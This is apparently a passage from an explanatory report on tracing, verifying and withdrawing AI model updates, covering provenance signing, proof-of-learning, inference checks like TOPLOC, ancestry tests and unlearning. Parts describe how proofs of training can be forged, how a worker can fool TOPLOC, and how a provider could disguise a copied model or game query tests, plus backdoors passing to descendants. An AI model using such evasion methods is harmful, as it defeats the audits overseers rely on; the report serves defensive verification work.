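| Safety filter | Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter on 1 July 2026 | No |
| Server software | Bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers | No |
| Rounding of the weights | Hosts can run the same public model at different levels of precision | Same training, less exact numbers |

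System prompts are quick to change, which makes them useful in an emergency. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce much of the harm from an update before it began restoring the old weights. But mistakes and sabotage also spread quickly through system prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the three Grok incidents and a bad update for the third.

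Changes to server software can be harder to notice, even for the company responsible. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report that the bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Memory and tools can also carry changes from one copy to another. Some AI agents save notes that other copies can read later. If one copy saves a false note, every copy that reads it may repeat the error, even though its weights haven't changed. A faulty tool, such as a search service that returns the wrong documents, can affect them all in the same way.

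The right response to an incident depends on where the change is. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that some incidents require a company to isolate or delete memories, and others to retrain the model or withdraw its files. To tell these cases apart, the survey recommends logging the model version behind each response, the documents it retrieved, the inputs it sent to tools and the results of safety checks. If every bad answer used the same document, an investigator can start with that document. But if the company has since trained a new checkpoint on those answers, deleting the document may not be enough, because the error may now be in the weights too.

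## How the origin of an update can be recorded and proved

Logs help an investigator only if nobody has rewritten them. Cryptographic records make later changes detectable, and some methods also test whether a training run happened as its developer claims.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Finding two different files with the same hash should be infeasible. If someone changes the taxi model's weight from 1.6 to 1.7, the file no longer matches its published hash.

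A hash doesn't show who published the file, so the publisher adds a digital signature. Only a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

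1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file that belongs to the model, including its weights and settings.
2. It writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
4. A user downloads everything, checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

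The user also has to know whose signature to expect. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac says several accounts on Hugging Face publish models under the name Llama. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions as a demonstration. An impostor can also sign a model, and the signature will be valid for the impostor's key.

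Adoption is still patchy. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. As of July 2026, Maruseac's group was working with Kaggle, another model-sharing site, to sign models on upload and check them on its servers. He said frameworks such as PyTorch, which load and run models, might later check them automatically.

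Each signature file can currently hold only one claim, so a developer who trains, compresses and tests a model may need tens of files to record the whole history. The planned second version would combine these files, but its designers haven't settled on a format. One proposal puts each signature on its own line, but Maruseac worries that someone could delete a line.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files, but not that the publisher's claims about training are true or that the model is safe. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint from which training then resumed. If a company had signed the finished model without noticing the tampering, the signature would still have been valid.

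### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. It can include the model's version, licence, datasets and base model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for ordinary software, have begun to include fields for AI. Maruseac wants to feed such records into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool, so that a developer who finds a problem in a dataset can get a list of every model trained on it.

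Most public models don't supply enough information for that. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated CycloneDX bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Their tool collected what it could from each model's public page. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69.

| Information | Share of models |
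|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had text in the description field, but it was almost always a placeholder. Other fields, including intended use and training information, were empty in all 97,940 bills. These gaps probably come from the tool as much as from the developers, since at least some model pages do describe their training. The published results don't include a field for the base model, so the study can't show how often a bill would identify a model's parent.

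Even a complete bill of materials is only a list of claims. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that creates and signs the bill during training and includes hashes of the datasets. This makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards, but an outsider still can't tell from the bill whether the training used only those datasets.

### Repeating parts of a training run

Proof-of-learning tests a claim about training by repeating some of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which the trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the training settings, a list of the examples used in each step, and their hashes. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. This method checks how an update was produced, whereas Gauntlet measures whether the update helps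 the model.

To save time, the verifier repeats only the stretches with the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the data). Suppose a run has 10 epochs of 1,000 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. A verifier that checks one 100-step stretch per epoch repeats a tenth of the training. The trainer has to store 100 checkpoints, which would take 200 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. In a later variant, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 50 of 1,000 epochs took 6.1% of the training time.

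A fine-tuned model needs its parent's proof as well as its own. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few steps and claim to have started from lucky random weights. The chance of rejecting an honest chain of proofs grows with its length. If a verifier accepts an honest proof 98% of the time, it accepts a chain of three only 94% of the time.

The main weakness is that proofs can be forged. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers have since found ways to make false proofs with little computation. In the taxi model, different rides can produce the same change, so a trainer can hide a €3 ride by claiming a €5 ride at half the learning rate. A verifier who repeats the step will accept the claim. A forger can also construct examples that move a large model's weights in a chosen direction.

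*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method, proof-of-training-data, that makes this much harder. The trainer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing even one example changes both, so the trainer can't tailor examples to weights it has already reached.

The trainer stores checkpoints as before, but the verifier can also test them without repeating the training. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on, which gives a simple measure:

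memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

The score is the average error on unseen text minus the error on one example, so errors of 3.0 and 2.8 give a score of 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on that example. If the trainer invented the checkpoint, there will usually be no jump. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any stretches of training that the verifier repeats.

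In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, these checks exposed invented checkpoints, two runs spliced together, and training that skipped some of the declared data. Undeclared data is harder to find because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Repeating the affected stretch of training revealed it, but a trainer could escape detection by adding a modest amount in a few places. Choi and colleagues say that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist when training begins, so it would not work for Cursor's live updates. The verifier also has to see the trainer's data, weights and code.

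### Why repeated calculations differ

Both methods have to allow for small differences, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

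AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software and the number of requests handled together. This order can affect the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to pick the most likely token every time. A verifier that requires an exact match would therefore reject honest work, while one that tolerates large differences could miss cheating.

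Better records can remove much of this uncertainty. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that outputs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format and batch size were the same. A program running on an ordinary processor could even reproduce the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip. The exceptions were operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which affected some compressed models.

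Cankaya's experiments cover only running a model. For training, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) obtained identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip by recording how the first machine rounded its numbers and making the second round the same way. The larger of its two main test models had only 117 million weights.

### Checking work done on other people's machines

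INTELLECT-2's workers used a method called TOPLOC to make the compact record they sent with each answer. For every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses these values and their positions into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for all of the layer's activations.

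The verifier puts the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token. It then compares the values. Computers store each value as digits and an exponent that sets the scale, as in scientific notation. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart.

In tests with different chips and software, honest workers had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

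These were large changes, and Ong and colleagues say that slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt is much harder to detect. A worker can also have a model that needs less compute write the text, then run the text through the correct model to create a valid record. TOPLOC therefore shows that the correct model could have processed the text, but not that this model wrote it. Jaghouar and colleagues separately checked how INTELLECT-2's workers chose their tokens.

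Karvonen and colleagues instead give the worker and verifier the same random seed, the number that determines the random part of each token choice. Over 98% of the tokens then match, so a worker has little freedom to substitute other text. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that certain training code turned a hidden dataset into a hidden model. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving that a model produced a single answer, because training involves a long series of calculations, each building on the last.

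A 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. Researchers have since reduced the work by proving only the training of a LoRA adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced this kind of proof for language models. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove with a rank-8 adapter and 31 seconds with a rank-16 adapter. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take nearly two days. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second on a laptop.

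That may be practical for a small adapter, but not for a run like Covenant-72B. At the rank-8 adapter's proving time per token, proving one participant's 12 million tokens from a single 20-minute round would take over 27 hours. It would take even longer in practice because Covenant's participants trained the whole model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by instead having the developer prove how well the finished model scores on test texts. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and an auditor then chooses the texts. Because the developer can't see the texts in advance, it can't train the model specially on them.

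With 512 tokens of text, a proof takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof may take longer. The method can confirm claims about what a checkpoint does, but not about how it was trained.

Other proofs cover a single property of an update. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) proves that a federated update's size lies between a minimum and a maximum. For a small image network, the proof took 26 seconds on an ordinary processor and 2.6 seconds on a graphics chip.

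Even a complete proof of training would not show that the data was trustworthy. If a dataset contained poisoned examples, the developer could truthfully prove that it had trained the model on them.

### A record for one averaged update

The taxi model can show what a useful record would contain. Learners A and B start from a weight of 1 and submit changes of +0.4 and +0.8. A coordinator averages them and publishes a new weight of 1.6. Each learner attaches a long random number to its data and its change before hashing them, because otherwise anyone could guess a value as short as 0.4, hash it, and see whether the hashes match.

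| Field | Entry | Checkable | Merely asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Hash of the file containing 1 | Whether a file is the stated parent | How the parent was trained |
| Contributors | A's and B's public keys and signatures | Which keys signed the changes | Who controls the keys |
| Changes | Hashes of +0.4 and +0.8 | Whether saved changes match those submitted | That they came from honest training |
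| Averaging weights | ½ and ½ | Whether 1 + ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 1.6 | That A and B had equal amounts of data |
| Data commitments | Hashes of A's and B's ride records | Whether records revealed later are the same | That the rides were real and nobody used other data |
| Code version and settings | Hash of the code; learning rate 0.1 | Whether repeating the training gives the same changes | That this code actually ran |
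| Output | Hash of the file containing 1.6 | Whether a released model is this version | That the model is safe |
| Coordinator's signature | Signature over all the fields above, with a date | Which key signed the record, and whether anyone has altered it | The date, unless an independent log confirms it |

If someone intercepts B's change and multiplies it by ten, B's signature no longer matches and the coordinator can reject the change. If B itself signs a change of +8, the signature is valid, but an auditor who obtains B's data can repeat the training and get +0.8 instead.

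A real record would need more fields. To repeat the training exactly, an auditor needs the chip type, software versions and random seeds, plus the momentum carried over from earlier rounds if the outer optimiser uses it. With secure aggregation, the coordinator never sees the individual changes, so it can list only cryptographic commitments to them.

Storage is a problem only if someone keeps the full updates rather than only their hashes. Training Covenant-72B used about 17 updates of two gigabytes in each of roughly 5,000 rounds, or about 170 terabytes in all. The hashes would fit in less than three megabytes, but nobody can reconstruct an update from its hash. If only the hashes were kept and the contributors have deleted their files, an investigator can no longer check whether the coordinator averaged the updates correctly.

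## How a model's ancestry can be inferred when records are missing

Signed records are often missing, and most public models are published without even naming a parent model. Investigators can instead look for similarities between models, because a fine-tuned model's weights and answers usually stay close to its parent's. Comparing hashes doesn't work, because fine-tuning changes the hash completely. Some tests compare the weights directly and require both models' files. Others compare only the models' answers to prompts, so they also work on products such as Composer, whose weights are private.

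### Comparing the weights

Unrelated models can look related because they share a design, as Thakur and Khoury (2026) explain in *Training Leaves Traces*. In most language models, each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Multiplying a block's first matrix by its last gives a square matrix *M* that maps the block's input to its correction. In trained models with this design, *M* tends to contain a multiple of the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Independently trained models share this pattern, so it is not evidence of ancestry.

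The test removes the pattern and compares what is left:

1. For each block, compute *M*.
2. Subtract the average of its diagonal entries from each of those entries.
3. Pair up the two models' blocks and measure the cosine similarity of the remainders.
4. Average the similarities over all blocks.
5. Call the models related if they score higher than every model known to be independent.

The second step, as a formula, is

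*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*) / *d*) *I*

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* the number of rows and *I* the identity matrix.

Suppose model A has a matrix with rows (5, 1) and (0, 3), and an unrelated model B has one with rows (5, −2) and (0, 3). The cosine similarity of the two matrices is 0.88. The diagonal entries of each matrix average 4, and subtracting 4 from each of them leaves rows (1, 1) and (0, −1) for A, and (1, −2) and (0, −1) for B. These remainders have a cosine similarity of 0. After the same subtraction, a fine-tuned version of A with rows (5, 1.2) and (0, 3) has a similarity of 0.996 to A.

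In real models the false resemblance is much smaller. Thakur and Khoury trained small GPT-2-style models with 30 million weights, and independent ones scored 0.027 against each other before the correction and 0.0015 after it. The uncorrected comparison also separated related from unrelated pairs without error, so here the correction only widened the margin. These are the corrected scores for the 45 pairs in the main test:

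| Relationship to the original model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to fewer bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged with it | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30% to 70% of weights set to zero) | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 21 | 0.003 |

The distilled students score near zero because they started from random weights. A student that started from a Qwen model would match Qwen, whichever model was its teacher.

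The test also worked on ten public models with the same dimensions as Meta's Llama 2 7B. Two ordinary fine-tunes scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The method can't compare models that differ in width or number of layers.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The tool modelDNA infers a model's parent from a sample of its weights, without downloading the whole model. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes. It chooses which positions to read using only each layer's role, number and size, so it samples the same places in every model of the same shape. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models with documented parents, from families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates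 every time and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs.

The samples take weights from the same positions in every model, so a merged model's sample mixes its parents' samples in the same proportions as the full merge. The earlier base has weights (1, 1), its medical fine-tune has (1.4, 1) and its legal fine-tune has (1, 0.8). Suppose an investigator finds a model with weights (1.2, 0.9). Subtracting the base leaves changes of (0.2, −0.1) for the unknown model, (0.4, 0) for the medical fine-tune and (0, −0.2) for the legal one. Adding half of each fine-tune's change gives exactly the unknown model's change, so the two were merged in equal proportions. With real models, the tool finds the proportions that best fit about 500,000 sampled weights.

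Monarch-7B is a merge of three Mistral descendants, with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The result still fell below the threshold for certifying the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had deleted changes at random, which left a lot of difference unexplained. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold high because a plain fine-tune can also look slightly like a mixture of its relatives.

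The answer also depends on which models are listed as candidates. When the true parent of another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, was left out and its grandparents were listed instead, the fit assigned 44% to one grandparent. That figure reflects shared ancestry, not a proportion anyone had used in a merge recipe. The tests covered only three merges, each with seven billion weights.

### Comparing the answers

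If two students give the same right answers, nobody suspects copying, but the same unusual wrong answers are suspicious. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply this idea to language models:

1. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the source model, with each question's options in several orders.
2. They keep questions on which it consistently prefers the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually doesn't.
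3. They rank these and keep the best 40.
4. They ask the suspect model the 40 questions in four orders each, which gives 160 answers.
5. The score is the share of answers that match the source's.

The choice of questions strongly affects how well matching answers distinguish related models from unrelated ones. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its chat version 32 times and as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, it matched its chat version 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B 10 times.

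The full test covered 56 public models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OLMo families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They formed 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related ones. The best competing method identified 19.4%, but this gap overstates Stemma's advantage, because the competing methods performed poorly when chat formatting differed between models. When every model received plain prompts, Stemma identified 89.8% and the best competing method 81.6%.

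Stemma needs the source model's probabilities to choose its questions, but it needs only text from the suspected model. It therefore suits a developer who thinks a rival's product contains the developer's own model.

### A guarantee about missed ancestors

An investigator often has several possible ancestors to consider rather than just one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this case with a statistical guarantee. One version compares the next token each model predicts for many unfinished sentences.

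Suppose the unknown model disagrees with four candidates on 70% of prompts and with a fifth on 40%. The average is 64%, so the fifth candidate is 24 points closer than average. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the procedure shuffles the results among the candidates separately for each prompt and recomputes the gap, 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the shuffles produce a gap at least this extreme, the procedure moves the fifth candidate into the set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the other four. It then stops because those four are equally distant from the unknown model.

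The guarantee is

P(the set contains every true ancestor) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the chosen error rate, here 5%. It holds in the limit of many independently chosen prompts, and only for ancestors on the candidate list.

The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the unknown model. Qiu and colleagues' measurements show that a model resembles its grandparent less than its parent, so strictly the proof covers the parent but not the grandparent. The guarantee limits only missed ancestors, not false matches, so the set can include an unrelated model that is unusually close for some other reason.

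The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models from Hugging Face, most with up to three billion weights, and used about 100,000 prompts. When a list of 50 candidates included a parent and a grandparent, the set chosen from it contained both of them 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members.

### Shared data and distilled students

Models can give similar answers because they learned from similar text. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the 20 most likely next tokens on 250 prompts for 32 models from nine families. After a correction for shared vocabulary, similarity averaged 0.17 for 418 pairs with no documented relationship. It averaged 0.33 for three pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base, and 0.35 for three pairs that had trained on identical data but shared no weights, so this measure did not distinguish shared training data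 from shared ancestry.

This makes distilled students hard to pick out. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues compared the first tokens of answers from 13 models, including four students of the DeepSeek-R1 project, with those of DeepSeek-V3. Two of the students agreed with V3 on 85% of prompts, but so did InternLM, which is not a student, and two Qwen3 models agreed on 86%. As a group, the students did not stand out from the other models (*p* = 0.13). The students copied the reasoning of R1, a close relative of V3, so a comparison with R1 itself might have shown more.

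The student built on Llama agreed with V3 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size. An investigator who knows a student's base may therefore be able to detect a shift towards the teacher. But this is only one pair of models, and an accuser would have to rule out other training that could have caused the same shift.

Stemma's results don't show whether the test can find a distilled model's teacher. Its test set includes models labelled "distilled", but Zhang and colleagues counted them as relatives of the base model they started from.

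### Which model is the parent

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so if model A matches model B, either may have come from the other, or both from a third model. To infer the direction, Ogawa and colleagues use the higher probability that a fine-tuned model and its children assign to that model's training examples.

Suppose model P was fine-tuned on mathematics, and C is P after further training on translation. Going from P to C, the score on translation examples rises by 0.5 and the score on mathematics stays the same. Going from C to P, translation falls by 0.5. A true parent should show one rise and no falls, so the method scores each possible parent as follows:

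score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, size of the largest fall)

P scores 0.5 as the parent of C, while C scores −0.5 as the parent of P. A grandparent would show two rises, so it would score lower than the parent. The method then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues' method had a 74% success rate on 25 Llama and Qwen family trees when it used the actual training examples. With other examples from the same sources, its success rate fell to 56%, compared with 51% for a simpler method based on similar answers. Both methods were given the root of the tree in advance. Ogawa and colleagues' method also needs a list of every task used in the family, and it can't handle merges.

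Weights are better at showing which models are directly related. In the same experiment, a comparison of weight changes found every parent-child link in every tree, but not which model was the parent. An earlier method, MoTHer, infers that from the shape of the weight distribution. Outside the laboratory, release dates and old copies of files may be more convincing evidence than either method, although a company can keep a model private for months before releasing it.

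### Why small error rates matter

Even a test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of unrelated models would produce about 2,900 false matches if applied to 2.9 million of them, about the number of models on Hugging Face. If IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 undocumented descendants, as many as it has recorded ones, and the test found them all, only about 5% of the matches would be real. At the 1% false-positive rate used to evaluate Stemma, there would be 29,000 false matches.

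None of these studies is large enough to establish an error rate of 0.1%. modelDNA found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but even if those pairs were fully independent, the true rate could still be almost 3%. Thakur and Khoury's test is more limited. If a suspect scores higher than *n* independent models, the smallest *p*-value the ranking can support is 1 / (*n* + 1). With seven independent models, that is 12.5%. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 independently trained models of the same shape, and nobody has trained that many at the size of Llama 2. The large gap between the scores is still good evidence, but it can't be turned into a precise error rate.

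Investigators can reduce false matches by narrowing the search before testing, for example by excluding models with the wrong number of layers, which are unlikely to be plain fine-tunes. A second test also helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it wrongly passes 1% of the 2,900 false matches, 29 remain. Two tests based on models' answers would probably leave more, because shared training data could fool both. It therefore makes sense to follow a query test with a weight test where the weight files are available.

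### Deliberate disguise

Someone who has copied a model can disguise it without changing what it does, either by reordering its internal units or by doubling one weight and halving another that it is multiplied by. Thakur and Khoury's test still works after either change because it compares products of matrices, which stay the same. When they shuffled the internal units of fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with seven or eight billion weights, ordinary cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal, while their own score hardly changed.

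Further training is harder to defend against. Thakur and Khoury trained a small network specifically to lower its score, which made it indistinguishable from an independent one but increased its error by 1.5%. They did not try this on a large language model. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their tool can withstand an opponent willing to retrain a model.

A provider could evade query tests by recognising the test questions and altering its answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider does not try this, and most of their questions come from one public collection. Private questions would make evasion harder.

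### What a match can support

In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied the accusation, and the group's code repository went offline, so no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The correlation was hard to interpret without scores for other pairs of models, and those also came from the accusers, who reported about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for derived ones. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore print scores for unrelated models beside every result and describe a match as "statistically consistent with derivation".

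In a licence dispute, a strong weight match can show that two models almost certainly share ancestry, but the accuser still has to show which model came first, that the licence covered the use, and that the other side broke the licence's terms. Composer 2 would presumably have matched Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot said the use was authorised. Zhang and colleagues write that a Stemma score should never be the only basis for enforcement.

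A failed match doesn't prove that a model is independent either. The true parent may be missing from the list of candidates, or the developer may have distilled a model without using its weights. Qiu and colleagues propose using their *p*-value as a "non-infringement score", which averaged above 0.85 for unrelated models and near zero for derived ones, but a high *p*-value means only that no candidate on the list was unusually close.

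A safety recall can use much weaker evidence. If a base model turns out to contain a backdoor, missing a descendant leaves the backdoor in use, while a false match may only lead to an unnecessary test. The investigator can therefore set a low threshold for a match and ask the owners of all matching models to test for the backdoor. The direction of descent also matters, because a backdoor planted in a fine-tuned model passes to its children but not to its parent. If nobody can establish which model is the parent, it is safer to test both.

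## How an update can be withdrawn after it has spread

After finding the models that contain a harmful update, the developer can remove it in three ways. The choice depends mostly on what the developer has kept.

| Method | What the developer must have kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | The weights from before the update | Removes the update and everything learned since |
| Exact unlearning: retraining without the contribution | The other training data, the code and settings, and a starting point from before the update | Removes only the contribution, often at nearly the cost of the original training |
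| Approximate unlearning: adjusting the finished weights | The examples to forget, and often a sample of other data | Weakens the contribution's effects but may not remove them |

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is the quickest way to withdraw an update, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update this way. A developer that wants to continue training also needs the optimiser state saved at the same point. If it combined the old weights with the current momentum, the next training steps would reapply part of the withdrawn update.

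### Why subtraction usually fails

Looking up the recorded update and subtracting it would take less computation. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5. Participant A's error is (*w* − 1)² / 2, so its gradient at 0 is −1 and its step moves the weight to 0.5. Participant B's error is *w*² / 2, so its gradient at 0.5 is 0.5 and its step moves the weight to 0.25.

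Subtracting A's recorded change of 0.5 leaves the weight at −0.25. Without A, the weight would have stayed at 0, because B's gradient there is 0. B made its change of −0.25 in response to A's, and the subtraction doesn't remove it. The right amount to subtract is 0.25, but nobody can work that out from A's record alone, because it depends on how B's training reacted to A's change, and so on B's data.

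If B had come first, the weight would have stayed at 0, A would have moved it to 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 would have correctly returned it to 0. Subtraction is therefore safe for the latest update but not for one that later training has built on. *DRAGD* (2025) mentions a federated method that subtracts a participant's accumulated updates anyway, then uses distillation to repair the model.

### Repeating the training without the contribution

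*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that repeats a training run exactly, but without the deleted examples. During the original run, the system logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. When a deletion request arrives, it loads the last checkpoint from before the first deleted example and trains again from there. It replaces each deleted example with a zero-weight dummy, so the remaining examples stay in their original batches.

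The dummies matter because training without the same data can produce different models. When Abdullah X removed the same examples and repacked the rest into new batches, the weights came out different.

On a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the system removed 5% of the examples and matched a separate run of the same procedure in every bit. The log took up 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But the deletion took 3,136 seconds, and the original training had taken 3,183. The deleted examples were scattered through the run, so the system had to go back to the beginning. If a run goes through its data once and *m* deleted examples fall at random places in it, the share to repeat is on average about

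*m* / (*m* + 1)

That is half the run for one example and 95% of it for 20 examples. These tests also used a single graphics chip, where repeating a run exactly is much easier than across many machines.

The same reasoning applies to participants. Removing a DiLoCo learner that contributed from the first round means repeating the whole run. Removing an attacker who joined Covenant-72B's run 100 rounds before the end would mean repeating only about 2% of it. The other participants would have to train again for those rounds because their stored updates, like B's −0.25, are responses to the attacker's.

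### Dividing the data in advance

A developer can reduce the computation needed to delete a training example by limiting how far each example's influence spreads. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). As *Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) explains, SISA splits the data into shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before training on each slice. *IDSISA* (2026), a recent variant, goes back to the checkpoint before the deleted data.

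With ten equal shards, deleting one example means retraining at most a tenth of the system. Deleting ten examples scattered at random would affect six or seven shards on average, so the benefit shrinks quickly as deletions add up. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but the developer has more models to maintain, and each learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. SISA also has to be in place before training starts. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), it is impractical for a model already trained and released.

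*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Each data owner trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, and a user can leave out any expert without further training. Adding the owners' experts improved results by an average of 41% over the general expert alone, so removing one can make the model considerably less capable.

### Removing a participant from federated learning

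In federated learning the server can't retrain by itself, because it doesn't have the data. In a method called FedEraser, the server stores every participant's past updates. When one participant leaves, the others do some extra training to correct the stored updates. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) reports that this is up to four times faster than retraining.

PDF, the method in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026), stores much less. For each participant, it keeps only two numbers and the average direction of the participant's updates to the model's last layer. When the server has to remove a participant, it picks others whose updates agreed with the shared model's progress but not with the removed participant's updates. Only these participants take part in 20 further rounds of training.

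In the tests, one of 64 participants had sabotaged its labels, and 25 of the others helped remove it. The table gives results for small image classifiers when the participants' data differed a lot. CIFAR-10 has ten categories of image and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. The data sent includes what was sent during the original training.

| Method | Accuracy on remaining data, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on remaining data, CIFAR-100 | Data sent, CIFAR-10 |
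|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 55.3% | 55.2% | 845 GB |
| PDF, balanced setting | 54.5% | 48.4% | 259 GB |
| FedEraser | 9.7% | 4.0% | 236 GB |

PDF came close to full retraining on the easier task but fell almost seven points short on the harder one. FedEraser's performance collapsed, but Nguyen and Pham ran the comparison themselves, and FedEraser's designers might have tuned it better. On the removed participant's own data, PDF scored 0% on CIFAR-10 and the retrained model scored 6.9%. The goal is to match a model that never saw that data, so a lower score isn't necessarily better.

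Both methods need the server to see each participant's updates. Secure aggregation prevents this, so a system that hides who sent what also makes it harder to remove anyone's updates later.

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

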